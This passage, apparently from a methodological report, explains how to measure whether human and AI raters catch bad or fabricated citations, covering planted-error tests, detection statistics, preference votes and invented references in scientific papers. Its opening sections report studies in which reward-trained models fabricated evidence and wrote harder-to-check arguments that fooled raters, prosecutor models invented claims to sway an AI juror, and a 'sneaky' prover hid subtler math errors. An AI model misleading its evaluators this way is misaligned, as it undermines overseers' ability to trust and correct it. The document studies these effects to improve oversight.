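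Both the untrained and trained models tended to fabricate evidence, but the trained model's evidence fitted its answer better. Raters sometimes noticed that the untrained model's fabricated evidence was nonsense or even supported the other answer. They were more likely to accept the trained model's fabrications as direct evidence.

The trained model also quoted real passages that didn't establish its claim. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both the trained and untrained models wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story. A rater pointed out that the untrained model's quotation didn't rule out robots, but a rater who saw the trained model's quotations thought they provided the evidence needed. This is the same kind of flaw as a non-supporting citation, and raters missed it even though they could consult the story.

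Wen and colleagues present these as individual examples and don't count how often each kind occurred. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent and contained subtler errors in reasoning, so we can't attribute the fall in detection to bad evidence alone.

Training changed the programs in a similar way. In one case, a trained model's program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, which made raters depend more on tests that the programs could pass.

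### The dispute over the training setup

The experiment used small models from around 2023, with about 7 billion parameters, and critics have challenged how the researchers trained them. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model received only about the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text during reinforcement learning, although the texts averaged about 5,000. The reward model received the question and the argument but none of the text, so it could not check the evidence.

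Chandna and colleagues report that GPT-4o judged 86% to 89% of the shortened texts to lack the information needed to answer the question. They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full text, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose to more than 70%, instead of staying near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues then shortened the texts again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but, unlike in the original setup, didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but doesn't fully explain the original drop in accuracy. They didn't repeat the experiment with human raters. They also didn't retrain models with the task-specific reward or on programs, where they found that shortening affected roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

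In a reply published with the critique, Wen's team says it withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long sources. It adds that shortening is common in widely used training software and that the team never rewarded deception directly. But the original paper describes the setup as standard RLHF without mentioning either restriction, and the critique casts serious doubt on that description.

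The measurements of human detection are still useful because raters did miss more of the trained models' errors, whatever led the models to write that way. The restrictions also resemble a plausible problem with citations. A reward model that can't see the text is in much the same position as a rater who never opens a link, and a policy that sees only the beginning of a text can often do no better than guess and argue persuasively. A team should expect a better result if its raters read the sources and its policy can find good ones.

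### More fabrication, but easier to spot

Later work supports the view that optimizing for approval can make evidence worse, though its flaws are not always subtler. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test of political neutrality, it also raised unverified claims by 4.2% and *paltering* (misleading people with selective true statements) by 4.1%. These figures don't measure raters' ability to catch the problems.

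In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade an AI juror to convict. The reward was mainly the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Against a juror who began at 10%, the trained prosecutors invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one before training.

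To test how easy these fabricated claims were to recognize, the researchers then collected 100 from each of three checkpoints, taken before, halfway through and after training, and had every checkpoint judge every set. The same judge recognized later fabrications more easily than earlier ones, but later checkpoints were worse at judging the same claims.

This shows that optimization doesn't always make flaws subtler. The AI juror may have accepted obvious inventions, in which case training would not have rewarded hiding them. The experiment also shows why the judge and the material need to vary separately. If each checkpoint had judged only its own claims, the two effects would have worked against each other and the researchers couldn't have separated them. But these judges were the prosecutor models themselves, and human raters might find different fabrications obvious.

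### Training for answers that people can check

Training can also help raters if it rewards answers that are easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems.

They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate than they had been with the original model's solutions.

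The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds. A small *verifier* learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger *prover* earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The researchers began each new round by retraining the verifier on a mix that included solutions from earlier rounds, so tricks that had worked before became less useful.

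Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved many more problems. In the main human experiment, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments on a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions. Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies only in charts, without printing the numbers.

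The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one early solution, it added 45 and 90 and got 110. In a later one, it calculated the paint needed for three rooms by dividing 1,150 square feet by 400 square feet per gallon. It got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons instead of three. Contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions also fell over the rounds, but that evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month. Practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

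Training the prover to write solutions that are easier to check made it less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the originals, while a single prover trained in the older way reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

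For citations, a second model could similarly rewrite an answer so that each claim appears next to the passage that supports it. The answer key would be harder to produce than for math problems, where software can check the final answer, because deciding whether a source supports a claim often takes an expert. A team that trains a verifier on planted citations would also need separate items for measuring raters, or the policy might learn to avoid only the flaws in the test.

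### When planted items go out of date

Training can make flaws harder or easier to catch, and a fixed set of planted items won't show either change. Suppose the team made all its planted items in the plain style before training and reused them at every checkpoint. The table continues the selection example.

| Strength of training | Dense share of wrong answers | Detection of natural flaws | Detection on the old planted set |
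|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 47.5% | 60% |
| Weak (τ = 0.4) | 65% | 44% | 60% |
| Moderate (τ = 0.2) | 78% | 41% | 60% |
| Strong (τ = 0.1) | 92% | 37% | 60% |

The last column is accurate for plain answers, but the policy now rarely writes wrong answers that way. The equal-difficulty assumption is false from the start here and becomes less accurate as training continues. If 20% of natural answers are flawed throughout and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old 60% catch rate would make the share of flawed answers appear to fall from about 15% to 12%.

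Replacing the old set with a new one at every checkpoint makes it hard to tell why detection changed. If detection falls from 60% on the old items to 35% on the new ones, the new style may be harder to check, or the raters may be more tired or less experienced than before. To separate these explanations, the team needs to give raters both kinds of item at the same time.

### The same flaws in the old and the current style

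At each checkpoint, the team can plant the same flaws in answers written in both styles. For example, an old-style item could be the swapped-source caffeine answer, with its single link to Brandt's paper on naps. A current-style item could add the number of participants, a sentence about how the body breaks down caffeine, and three more links, while still citing Brandt's paper for the 25-minute delay. The other links have to support the other statements but not the delay, because a link that supported the delay would remove the flaw.

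Each item also needs a clean version, with the correct link to Okafor's trial. This gives four versions:

| | Swapped source | Correct source |
|---|---|---|
| **Old style** | Measures detection in the old style | Measures false alarms in the old style |
| **Current style** | Measures detection in the current style | Measures false alarms in the current style |

The same group of raters judges all four kinds of item during the same weeks. As before, each rater sees only one randomly chosen version of any answer, but every rater judges answers in both styles. Distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 35% rate again takes at least 60 flawed items per style.

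Raters may come to recognize old-style items they have seen before, so the team should use new items while keeping the style the same. It can do this by saving the earliest checkpoint and using it to write old-style answers throughout the project. The current policy should write the current-style answers, since a person's imitation might miss whatever makes them persuasive.

Editing one link in a sound answer may still be too easy a test, because Wen and colleagues' trained models wrote whole arguments to support their wrong answers. For some items, the team could instead give the current policy the wrong source and prompt it to defend the claim, much as Kirchner and colleagues prompted their sneaky prover. Experts would then have to recheck the whole answer, because the policy might introduce other flaws.

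A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that made this comparison in a live rating queue, although AI companies may run such tests without publishing them. The closest match, *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), tests automatic checks on an AI system that answers questions from databases, using 480 planted errors of eight kinds. Four rule-based checks each stopped every planted error of the kind they targeted, and checks by an AI judge stopped 70% to 90% of theirs. The full system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced naturally. It also stopped at least a third of the unchanged answers used as controls, so even the results on planted errors overstate what the checks added. The study has no human raters and doesn't follow a model through training, but it shows that planted errors can be caught much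 more often than natural ones.

Wen and colleagues come closer in another respect, because they compared answers from before and after training, using human raters and the same questions in both groups. A rating team would add planted flaws, clean controls and repeated measurements at later checkpoints to this design.

### Reading the results

Let *d* be a detection rate. The change since the first checkpoint then splits into two parts:

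$$d_{\text{current, now}}-d_{\text{old, first}}=(d_{\text{old, now}}-d_{\text{old, first}})+(d_{\text{current, now}}-d_{\text{old, now}})$$

The first part is the change in how well raters catch flaws in the old style. The second is the difference between how well today's raters catch flaws in the old style and in the new one. The table assumes that detection was 60% at the first checkpoint and that false alarms have stayed at 5% in both styles.

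| Old style now | Current style now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Neither the raters nor the style has changed detection of these flaws |
| 60% | 35% | The current style hides flaws |
| 45% | 45% | Raters have become worse at finding flaws, perhaps because they are rushed or new |
| 45% | 25% | Raters have become worse, and the current style is also harder |
| 60% | 75% | The current style is easier to check |
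| 75% | 50% | Raters have improved on the old style or recognize its items, but the current style is harder |

If the original raters are no longer available, the comparison between styles is still valid because the current raters judge both. But the comparison with the first checkpoint mixes changes in individual raters with changes in staff.

The false-alarm rate on clean controls can change the explanation for a drop in detection. Suppose detection is 60% in the old style and 35% in the current one. If false alarms are 5% in both, d′ falls from about 1.9 to 1.3, so raters find it harder to separate flawed answers from sound ones in the current style. Showing them the cited passages might help. But if false alarms in the current style are only 1%, d′ is about 1.9 in both. Raters then discriminate equally well but need to be more suspicious before they flag an answer in the current style,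 perhaps because they share users' taste for answers with many citations. Clearer instructions about when to flag an answer might be enough. Distinguishing a 5% false-alarm rate from a 1% rate takes about 280 clean controls per style, so the team may need many more controls than flawed items.

The number of flaws planted in each answer also affects the results. If the policy now puts three bad citations in a typical flawed answer, as it might if training had the effect that Wei and colleagues found, planting only one will understate how often raters catch flawed answers. A rater with an independent 35% chance of catching each flaw would catch at least one of three about 73% of the time. The team can report results both for single flaws, which are easier to compare over time, and for answers with a realistic number of flaws.

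The policy may also develop a kind of flaw the team hasn't thought to plant, which is another reason for experts to re-check some approved answers at major checkpoints. If the experts find far more flaws than the current-style detection rate implies, the planted items are still too easy.

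## Tests of AI raters on planted errors

AI models now do much of the rating that people used to do, and planted errors can test them too. In some ways they are easier to test than people, because they can judge thousands of items without tiring. If each judgment starts in a fresh session, it also can't be affected by how rare flaws were in earlier items or by an earlier version of the same answer, so a team can show the rater both the clean and the damaged version of every item. So far, AI raters catch nearly all of some kinds of flaw and only about half of others. Two of the tests below cannot count false alarms.

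### Errors planted in research papers

To build FLAWS, Xi and colleagues had an AI model list a paper's central claims and then rewrite passages so that one of the claims no longer held. This produced 713 damaged papers, 448 with errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 with errors by GPT-5. Machine-learning researchers checked the errors in 59 papers and judged 53 of Gemini's 59 errors (90%) and 57 of GPT-5's 59 (97%) to be valid. Most of the invalid ones restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper.

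GPT-5 did best, locating 39% of the errors when all of its excerpts, up to ten, were counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 20%. Much of the gap arises because GPT-5 typically named nine excerpts and Gemini four. When only the first excerpt counted, GPT-5 located 9% and Gemini 7%. FLAWS contains no undamaged papers, so its results don't show how many of GPT-5's extra excerpts were false alarms.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting important sentences instead of changing them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

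The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about pre-registration and reporting all measures, and no system flagged their absence. This is worrying for citation checking because an answer can overstate a finding by leaving out a limitation. A rater with the source open has an advantage over these systems, which saw only the edited paper. But Litvak also cites an earlier test in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when given the original.

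Pooling the eleven systems in Litvak's results table appears very effective, but together they made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates. Some presumably described real problems that the papers already had, but Litvak didn't check them. Without clean controls or a check of each comment, the test can't measure false alarms.

### Checking the answer key

Tampered ML avoids this problem by making the model pick the sounder of two designs. Each of its 1,858 items pairs a description of a published machine-learning experiment with a copy containing one planted flaw. Ebadian and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model picked the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the items and scored 79.6% on the others. Order mattered a lot for some models. Opus 4.6 picked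 the original in 66% of individual presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

Even Opus 5 did worse when it scored each design separately. It gave the original a higher score than the flawed copy in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Models also tended to favor flawed designs that sounded specific or followed common practice. In one case, a model preferred a design that leaked information it shouldn't have used, because the design disclosed the leak. A policy trained against such a rater could earn higher scores by adding detail, whether or not the detail was sound.

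People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 items, one person per item. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. They accepted 79% of the items, but the sample deliberately included many that strong models had gotten wrong. After weighting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the full set is valid.

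Items were more likely to be invalid where the models did worst. The validators accepted only 66% of the items that the three strongest models in an earlier round had all missed, compared with 93% of those that at least two had solved. So when an AI rater misses a planted flaw, there is a fair chance that the answer key is wrong. But re-checking only the misses and removing the bad items would make the raters look better than they are, because the solved group is far larger and so probably contains about as many invalid items.

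### Fake references

References are easier to score, because a cited paper either exists as described or doesn't. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) started with 982 real physics references. It left 356 unchanged and used GPT-4o-mini to change details such as authors, years or links in 300 and to turn the other 326 into references to plausible papers that don't exist.

Web search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's combined score for the three groups from 69%, when it worked from memory, to 81%. The researchers' own system, which retrieves the closest real paper and then compares the details, scored 89%. It did much better on invented papers (98%) than on real papers with altered details (82%). One fairly old model wrote all the planted fakes, so these scores may not carry over to fakes that occur naturally.

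*Source or It Didn't Happen* includes newer models and both kinds of fake. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the planted fakes and called 6% of the genuine references fake. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 87%, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 46%, with a rate of 3%. But GPT-5.5 called 64% of borderline references fake. These named real papers but used an author's nickname or gave a detail, such as a volume number, that no database could confirm.

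The researchers' system labeled 929 of the study's 957 natural fakes as fake. These may have been easier to catch than the planted fakes. Each planted fake had one wrong field, while the natural fakes that the system caught triggered an average of 2.24 different error labels. Conference chairs had flagged all the natural fakes, so the set also leaves out any that the chairs missed. The set contained no genuine references, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

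As with dead links, failing to find a reference doesn't prove that someone invented it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification of natural citations agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish papers that don't exist from papers missing from its databases. The researchers therefore sent citations that failed the check to an AI judge with web search.

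### One model's fall from 96% to 33%

*CiteAudit* tested the same systems on a generated set with planted fakes and a real-world set with natural ones. The generated set has 2,500 altered references and 3,586 genuine ones from official bibliographic records. The real-world set has 467 natural fakes and 2,889 genuine references, collected from manuscripts and other scholarly sources.

Its main score is *F1*, which combines the detection rate with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct:

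$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}}$$

On the generated set, GPT-5.2 had 2,284 hits, 216 misses and no false alarms, for an F1 of 95.5%. On the real-world set, it had 366 hits, 101 misses and 1,379 false alarms, for an F1 of 33.1%. Most of this fall has causes other than natural fakes being harder to catch than planted ones.

| System | Fakes caught (generated → real-world) | Genuine references flagged | F1 |
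|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% → 78% | 0% → 48% | 96% → 33% |
| GPTZero | 72% → 72% | 17% → 47% | 73% → 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% → 75% | 14% → 14% | 77% → 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% → 75% | 94% → 26% | 59% → 44% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 97% → 95% | 4% → 5% | 96% → 84% |

GPT-5.2 caught a smaller share of the natural fakes, but that alone would have lowered its F1 only to about 88%. Its results changed more on genuine references, almost half of which it wrongly flagged in the real-world set.

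The share of fakes in each set also affects F1. Fakes made up 41% of the generated set but only 14% of the real-world set, so each percentage point of false alarms lowered precision more on the real-world set. With the generated set's mix, GPT-5.2's real-world detection and false-alarm rates would have given an F1 of about 64%. Gemini 3 Pro's detection and false-alarm rates were the same on both sets, so the change in mix alone explains its 20-point drop in F1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 also fell, even though it was better at telling fakes from genuine references on the real-world set, where its d′ was 1.3, up from about 0.8.

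It is less clear why GPT-5.2 began rejecting genuine references. *CiteAudit* describes real-world references as noisier and more ambiguous, often with incomplete details, which could explain the false alarms from both GPT-5.2 and GPTZero. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised far fewer false alarms on the same references. *CiteAudit* also reports that commercial models didn't reliably search the web when told to, so the scores may partly reflect whether a model looked anything up.

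*CiteAudit* cites similar results from GPTZero, a commercial detector, as evidence that its planted fakes are realistic. That comparison leaves out the genuine references, on which GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled.

For four of the eight systems tested, the false-alarm rates in the two sets are also oddly close, agreeing to within 0.04 percentage points. Separate samples of this size would normally differ by about one point. *CiteAudit* doesn't explain the match, so someone should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the exact figures.

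If the figures are right, unrealistically tidy controls can badly distort an estimate of how many references are fake. GPT-5.2 flagged 52% of the real-world references. A team that applied the Rogan-Gladen correction with the rates from the generated set would estimate that 57% of the references were fake, when the true share was 14%. Most of this error came from the clean controls, although worries about the equal-difficulty assumption usually concern the planted flaws. A rating team should include sound citations with missing years, odd formatting and obscure sources among its controls.

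### Real sources that don't support the claim

AI raters have more trouble catching real citations that don't support the claim than catching fake ones. For *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), Verma took legal citations from US court opinions and briefs and introduced several kinds of errors. The easiest version cited an unrelated case, and the hardest cited the right case but the wrong page. Verma gave an AI model the legal passage and the text of the cited page, and asked whether the page supported the claim.

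The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. When they missed one, it was usually because the page discussed the same topic. Some of the wrong pages may have supported the claim by chance. In a small check, legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

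Verma also included undamaged citations, which makes it possible to calculate d′. The table gives the results for wrong pages in court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 1.4 |

The oldest of these models has the highest detection rate and Opus 4.6 the lowest, but detection rate also depends on how readily a model flags citations. The three newer models separate good citations from bad ones about equally well, and Opus 4.6 has a higher threshold for flagging one. Telling models to verify support on the cited page raised detection by 10 to 28 points in court opinions, but it also raised false alarms, so at least part of the gain may come from a lower threshold.

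AI raters still make many mistakes when they can search for sources. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted five kinds of flaw in excerpts from appellate briefs and added 300 AI-written descriptions of court rulings. A GPT-5 agent with search tools caught 84.4% of the flaws with an F1 of 55.0%, which implies that about 41% of its flags were correct. It caught 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misrepresented rulings and 53% of wrong page numbers. Some failures occurred because the agent couldn't get the court documents or their page numbers, a problem human raters also have with paywalled sources.

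AI raters can do better than this on flaws that were not planted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared an AI judge's flags for wrong or invented citations with the verdicts of a three-person legal team, and the two agreed in 91% of cases. The judge raised no false alarms, so every disagreement must have been a flaw that it missed.

AI raters can also rely too heavily on the information they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell that a cited document had been replaced by a newer one. With a correct record of replacements, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer of those citations than they had from the documents' text alone. Labeling the record as incomplete or unverified brought most judges nearly back to their text-only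 performance, including its false alarms. A team that gives its AI rater a reference database should therefore plant some flaws that the database doesn't reveal.

### Shared blind spots

Using several AI raters helps less if they miss the same flaws. In Tampered ML, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about 31% of the items on average. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed the same item at most 53 times out of 1,858, but this happened 290 times. A majority vote among them would have been wrong on 28% of items, barely better than using one model.

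Errors in the answer key explain some of this, since the validators doubted or rejected about a third of the items that all three models missed, but roughly 190 of those items remain. Some flaws are also hard for everyone, including people, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models learned the same mistakes from similar training data. But Verma found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tended to accept a page on the right topic, so choosing a rater from a different company may not help much with that flaw.

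A rater that shares its blind spots with the *policy* is a greater concern. Suppose many websites wrongly say that Okafor's caffeine trial lasted a month, and both models learned this in training. The policy repeats the mistake and cites the trial. If the rater relies on memory instead of reading the paper carefully, it will approve the claim. The same rater might easily catch a planted claim that the trial lasted ten years.

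FLAWS offers a rough test of whether models are worse at finding their own errors. On average, GPT-5 and Gemini found 27% of their own errors and 29% of each other's, a difference well within chance. GPT-5 found 31% of its own errors and 44% of Gemini's, but other models also had more trouble finding GPT-5's errors. Gemini found 23% of its own errors and 14% of GPT-5's. The similar averages are mildly reassuring, especially because Xi and colleagues had already removed the errors that each model caught in its own work.

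However, these models were following an instruction to break a claim, and a shared blind spot is more likely to show up in mistakes that the policy makes unintentionally. To test for one, a team could collect natural flaws from two policies built by different companies and have a rater from each company judge all of them. Suppose each rater catches 50% of the flaws from its own company's policy and 65% of the flaws from the other's. Neither a generally weak rater nor a generally difficult set of flaws could produce that pattern, so shared blind spots would be the likely explanation. Human experts have to find the flaws for this test by reading the sources, because similar AI models could miss the same flaws as the raters and leave them out of the answer key.

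## Evidence from preference votes and peer review

Most of the studies described so far were experiments, in which researchers set the task and often chose the flaws. Votes on AI answers and decisions by peer reviewers show how people respond to bad citations that nobody planted.

### Votes on answers with citations

Visitors to the public website Search Arena ask a question, get answers from two unnamed AI systems that can search the web, and vote for the better one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published about 24,000 of these conversations, with more than 12,000 votes, from seven weeks in the spring of 2025. To find out whether bad citations reduce an answer's votes, they downloaded the pages cited in about 800 conversations and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each citation as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting the claim.

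Answers with more supporting citations tended to win preference votes, but so did answers with more irrelevant ones, by almost the same margin. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Among the irrelevant citations, Miroyan and colleagues found loosely related sources, invented connections and claims that went slightly beyond the cited page. Many of these would count as non-supporting citations.

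Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar site, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature. They collected 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, each of whom had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. OpenAI's o4-mini labeled the citations in a random sample of 3,000 votes. Like Search Arena's users, the researchers favored answers with more supporting citations, but unlike them, they voted against answers with more irrelevant or contradicting ones.

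### From votes to coefficients

Both teams used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which estimates how strong each competitor is from the results of paired contests. They added a term for citations:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here β<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>B</sub> are the overall strengths of the AI models that wrote the two answers. Including them keeps citations from getting credit just because strong models cite more. The variable *z* is answer A's lead over answer B in some feature, such as the number of supporting citations, rescaled so that 1 is a lead of typical size. The coefficient γ measures how much that lead matters. The fitted values of β and γ are those that make the actual votes most probable.

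If the two models are equally strong and answer A has a typical lead in supporting citations, Search Arena's γ of 0.29 means that A wins 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.29</sup>), or about 57%, of the time instead of 50%. The table converts the other coefficients the same way.

| What answer A has more of | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 (wins 57%) | 0.155 (wins 54%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 (wins 57%) | −0.154 (wins 46%), including contradicting ones |
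| Citations of any kind | 0.209 (wins 55%) | 0.039 (wins 51%) |
| Text | 0.334 (wins 58%) | 0.141 (wins 54%) |

The gap between the first two rows matters most because it measures how differently voters treat good and bad citations. It is 0.02 in Search Arena and about 0.31 in SciArena.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, but 800 conversations are too few to establish this. With *n* votes between evenly matched answers, the standard error of a coefficient is at least about 1/√(0.25*n*), or 0.07 for 800 votes. The gap between the coefficients for the two kinds of citation then has a standard error of about 0.10, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.22. For SciArena's 3,000 votes, the same calculation gives a range of 0.21 to 0.41. The two groups of voters probably differ, but Search Arena's users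 may still have a modest preference for citations that support the claim.

These coefficients also describe correlations, and they depend on what else is in the regression. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed 12,249 of SciArena's votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. Their regression controlled for length, variety of sources and other factors, and let the effects differ between subjects, types of question and pairs of models. A typical lead in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5 percentage point lower chance of winning, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found a small positive association. A more varied set of sources was associated with a 1.8 point higher chance. When the variety of sources is fixed, extra citations are mostly repeats of the same few papers, which may explain why readers didn't like them.

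### Missing entries in the reference list

Hou and colleagues also studied 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which people with PhD-level training compared answers to scientific questions. These answers cite sources by number and end with a reference list. In some answers, the text cites a number that isn't in the list, or the list includes a source that the text never cites. Having more of these mismatches than the competing answer, by a typical margin, lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points.

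This is a large effect, but it concerns a different flaw from the ones in the table. A reader can see that reference 7 is missing without opening any sources. A mismatch may be a sign that the model invented a citation, but it can also be a formatting mistake. An answer with a perfect reference list can still cite Brandt's paper on naps for Okafor's result about caffeine.

Four AI models that judged the same answers without access to the sources did not clearly penalize mismatches. Hou and colleagues then planted flaws in one answer of each pair to see what these judges would react to. They changed the publication years, scrambled the words in the titles or swapped the web addresses between references. Wrong years and scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for the damaged answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapped addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant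 for just two of the four judges. One would expect this weaker effect from judges that can read a reference but can't open its link.

### Why the votes disagree

Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the difference between Search Arena and SciArena, since a researcher who knows a paper can recognize that it doesn't support the claim. But knowing a subject doesn't make people open sources. PhD-level participants in Venkit and colleagues' study clicked about one source per question. Łajewska and colleagues also found that crowdworkers who said they knew a topic were no better at spotting false answers. If expertise helped SciArena's voters, they may have remembered the papers rather than checked them.

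The tasks also differed. SciArena gave both models the same 30 passages and stripped the formatting from their answers, so the choice of citations was one of the main remaining differences. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search. A system that reads more pages may write a more informative answer and also attach more loosely related links. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its contests with a large search allowance and 57.6% with a medium one. Voters might have liked the extra information and ignored the links, and irrelevant citations would still have received a positive coefficient. The regression controls for average differences between systems, but not for differences between answers from the same system.

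Length could have a similar effect. Longer answers tend to contain more citations of every kind, and Search Arena's users had a much stronger preference for long answers. Neither team reports controlling for length when comparing supporting citations with irrelevant ones. A preference for long answers would raise both coefficients, which is roughly the pattern in Search Arena.

SciArena's flaws may also have been easier to see. Its answers name authors and years in the text, as in "Huang et al. 2023", so a researcher can notice an out-of-place paper while reading. A web link often shows little about the page's content. The strong reaction to mismatched reference lists in ResearchQA fits this explanation, although 169 comparisons are a small sample.

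Finally, the two teams labeled support differently. Search Arena's labeling instructions reserved "irrelevant" for claims completely unrelated to the page and had no category for partial support, so the AI had to put many borderline citations in one of three groups. SciArena combined irrelevant and contradicting citations, and the contradictions might account for much of the penalty. Labeling mistakes also make the two groups look more alike. If a fifth of the citations in each of SciArena's groups had belonged in the other, the gap would have shrunk from 0.31 to about 0.19. But such mistakes alone wouldn't turn a penalty for irrelevant citations into a reward, so they can't fully explain Search Arena's result.

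The published data can't separate these explanations, because the voters, questions, answers and labels all changed at once. An experiment could separate them by showing the same answers to researchers and members of the public, with some of the sources swapped at random. Length and informativeness would then be equal on average in the sound and flawed versions. Ding and colleagues did assign links at random, and found that irrelevant links raised trust compared with no links, though less than relevant links did. At least part of Search Arena's result is therefore probably a real effect of the links.

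### What a vote can't show

Even SciArena's clear penalty doesn't give a detection rate. When an answer had more bad citations than its rival by a typical margin, its chance of winning fell from 50% to about 46%. If everyone who noticed voted for the rival and the other voters split evenly, about 8% noticed, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.46. But the result would be the same if 40% noticed and only a fifth of them let it decide their vote. Also, *z* measures only the difference between the two answers, so the rival may have had bad citations too.

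A reward model trained on votes like Search Arena's would probably learn to score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a supporting one, whether voters missed the problem or saw it and didn't care. A rating team that wants to fix this needs to know which happened, because the remedies differ.

### Fake references that reach publication

Peer review offers another natural test. Earlier trials planted errors in manuscripts, but since 2023 authors have submitted papers with references that AI tools apparently invented, and moderators and reviewers have had to deal with them in their ordinary work.

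Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, which host papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The researchers searched for each title in large databases of scientific papers and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar. Some real references fail this search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The share that failed was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, so the researchers attributed the increase to references invented by AI. They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

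To see how many invented references moderation stops, the researchers obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected at arXiv, the largest preprint server in the study. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But moderators reject relatively few manuscripts, and the researchers estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past moderation.

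Journals don't seem to catch many of the invented references that reach them. The researchers traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and report that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Journals in the top tenth by scientific impact had fewer invented references than others, and those in the bottom tenth had more, with no steady trend in between.

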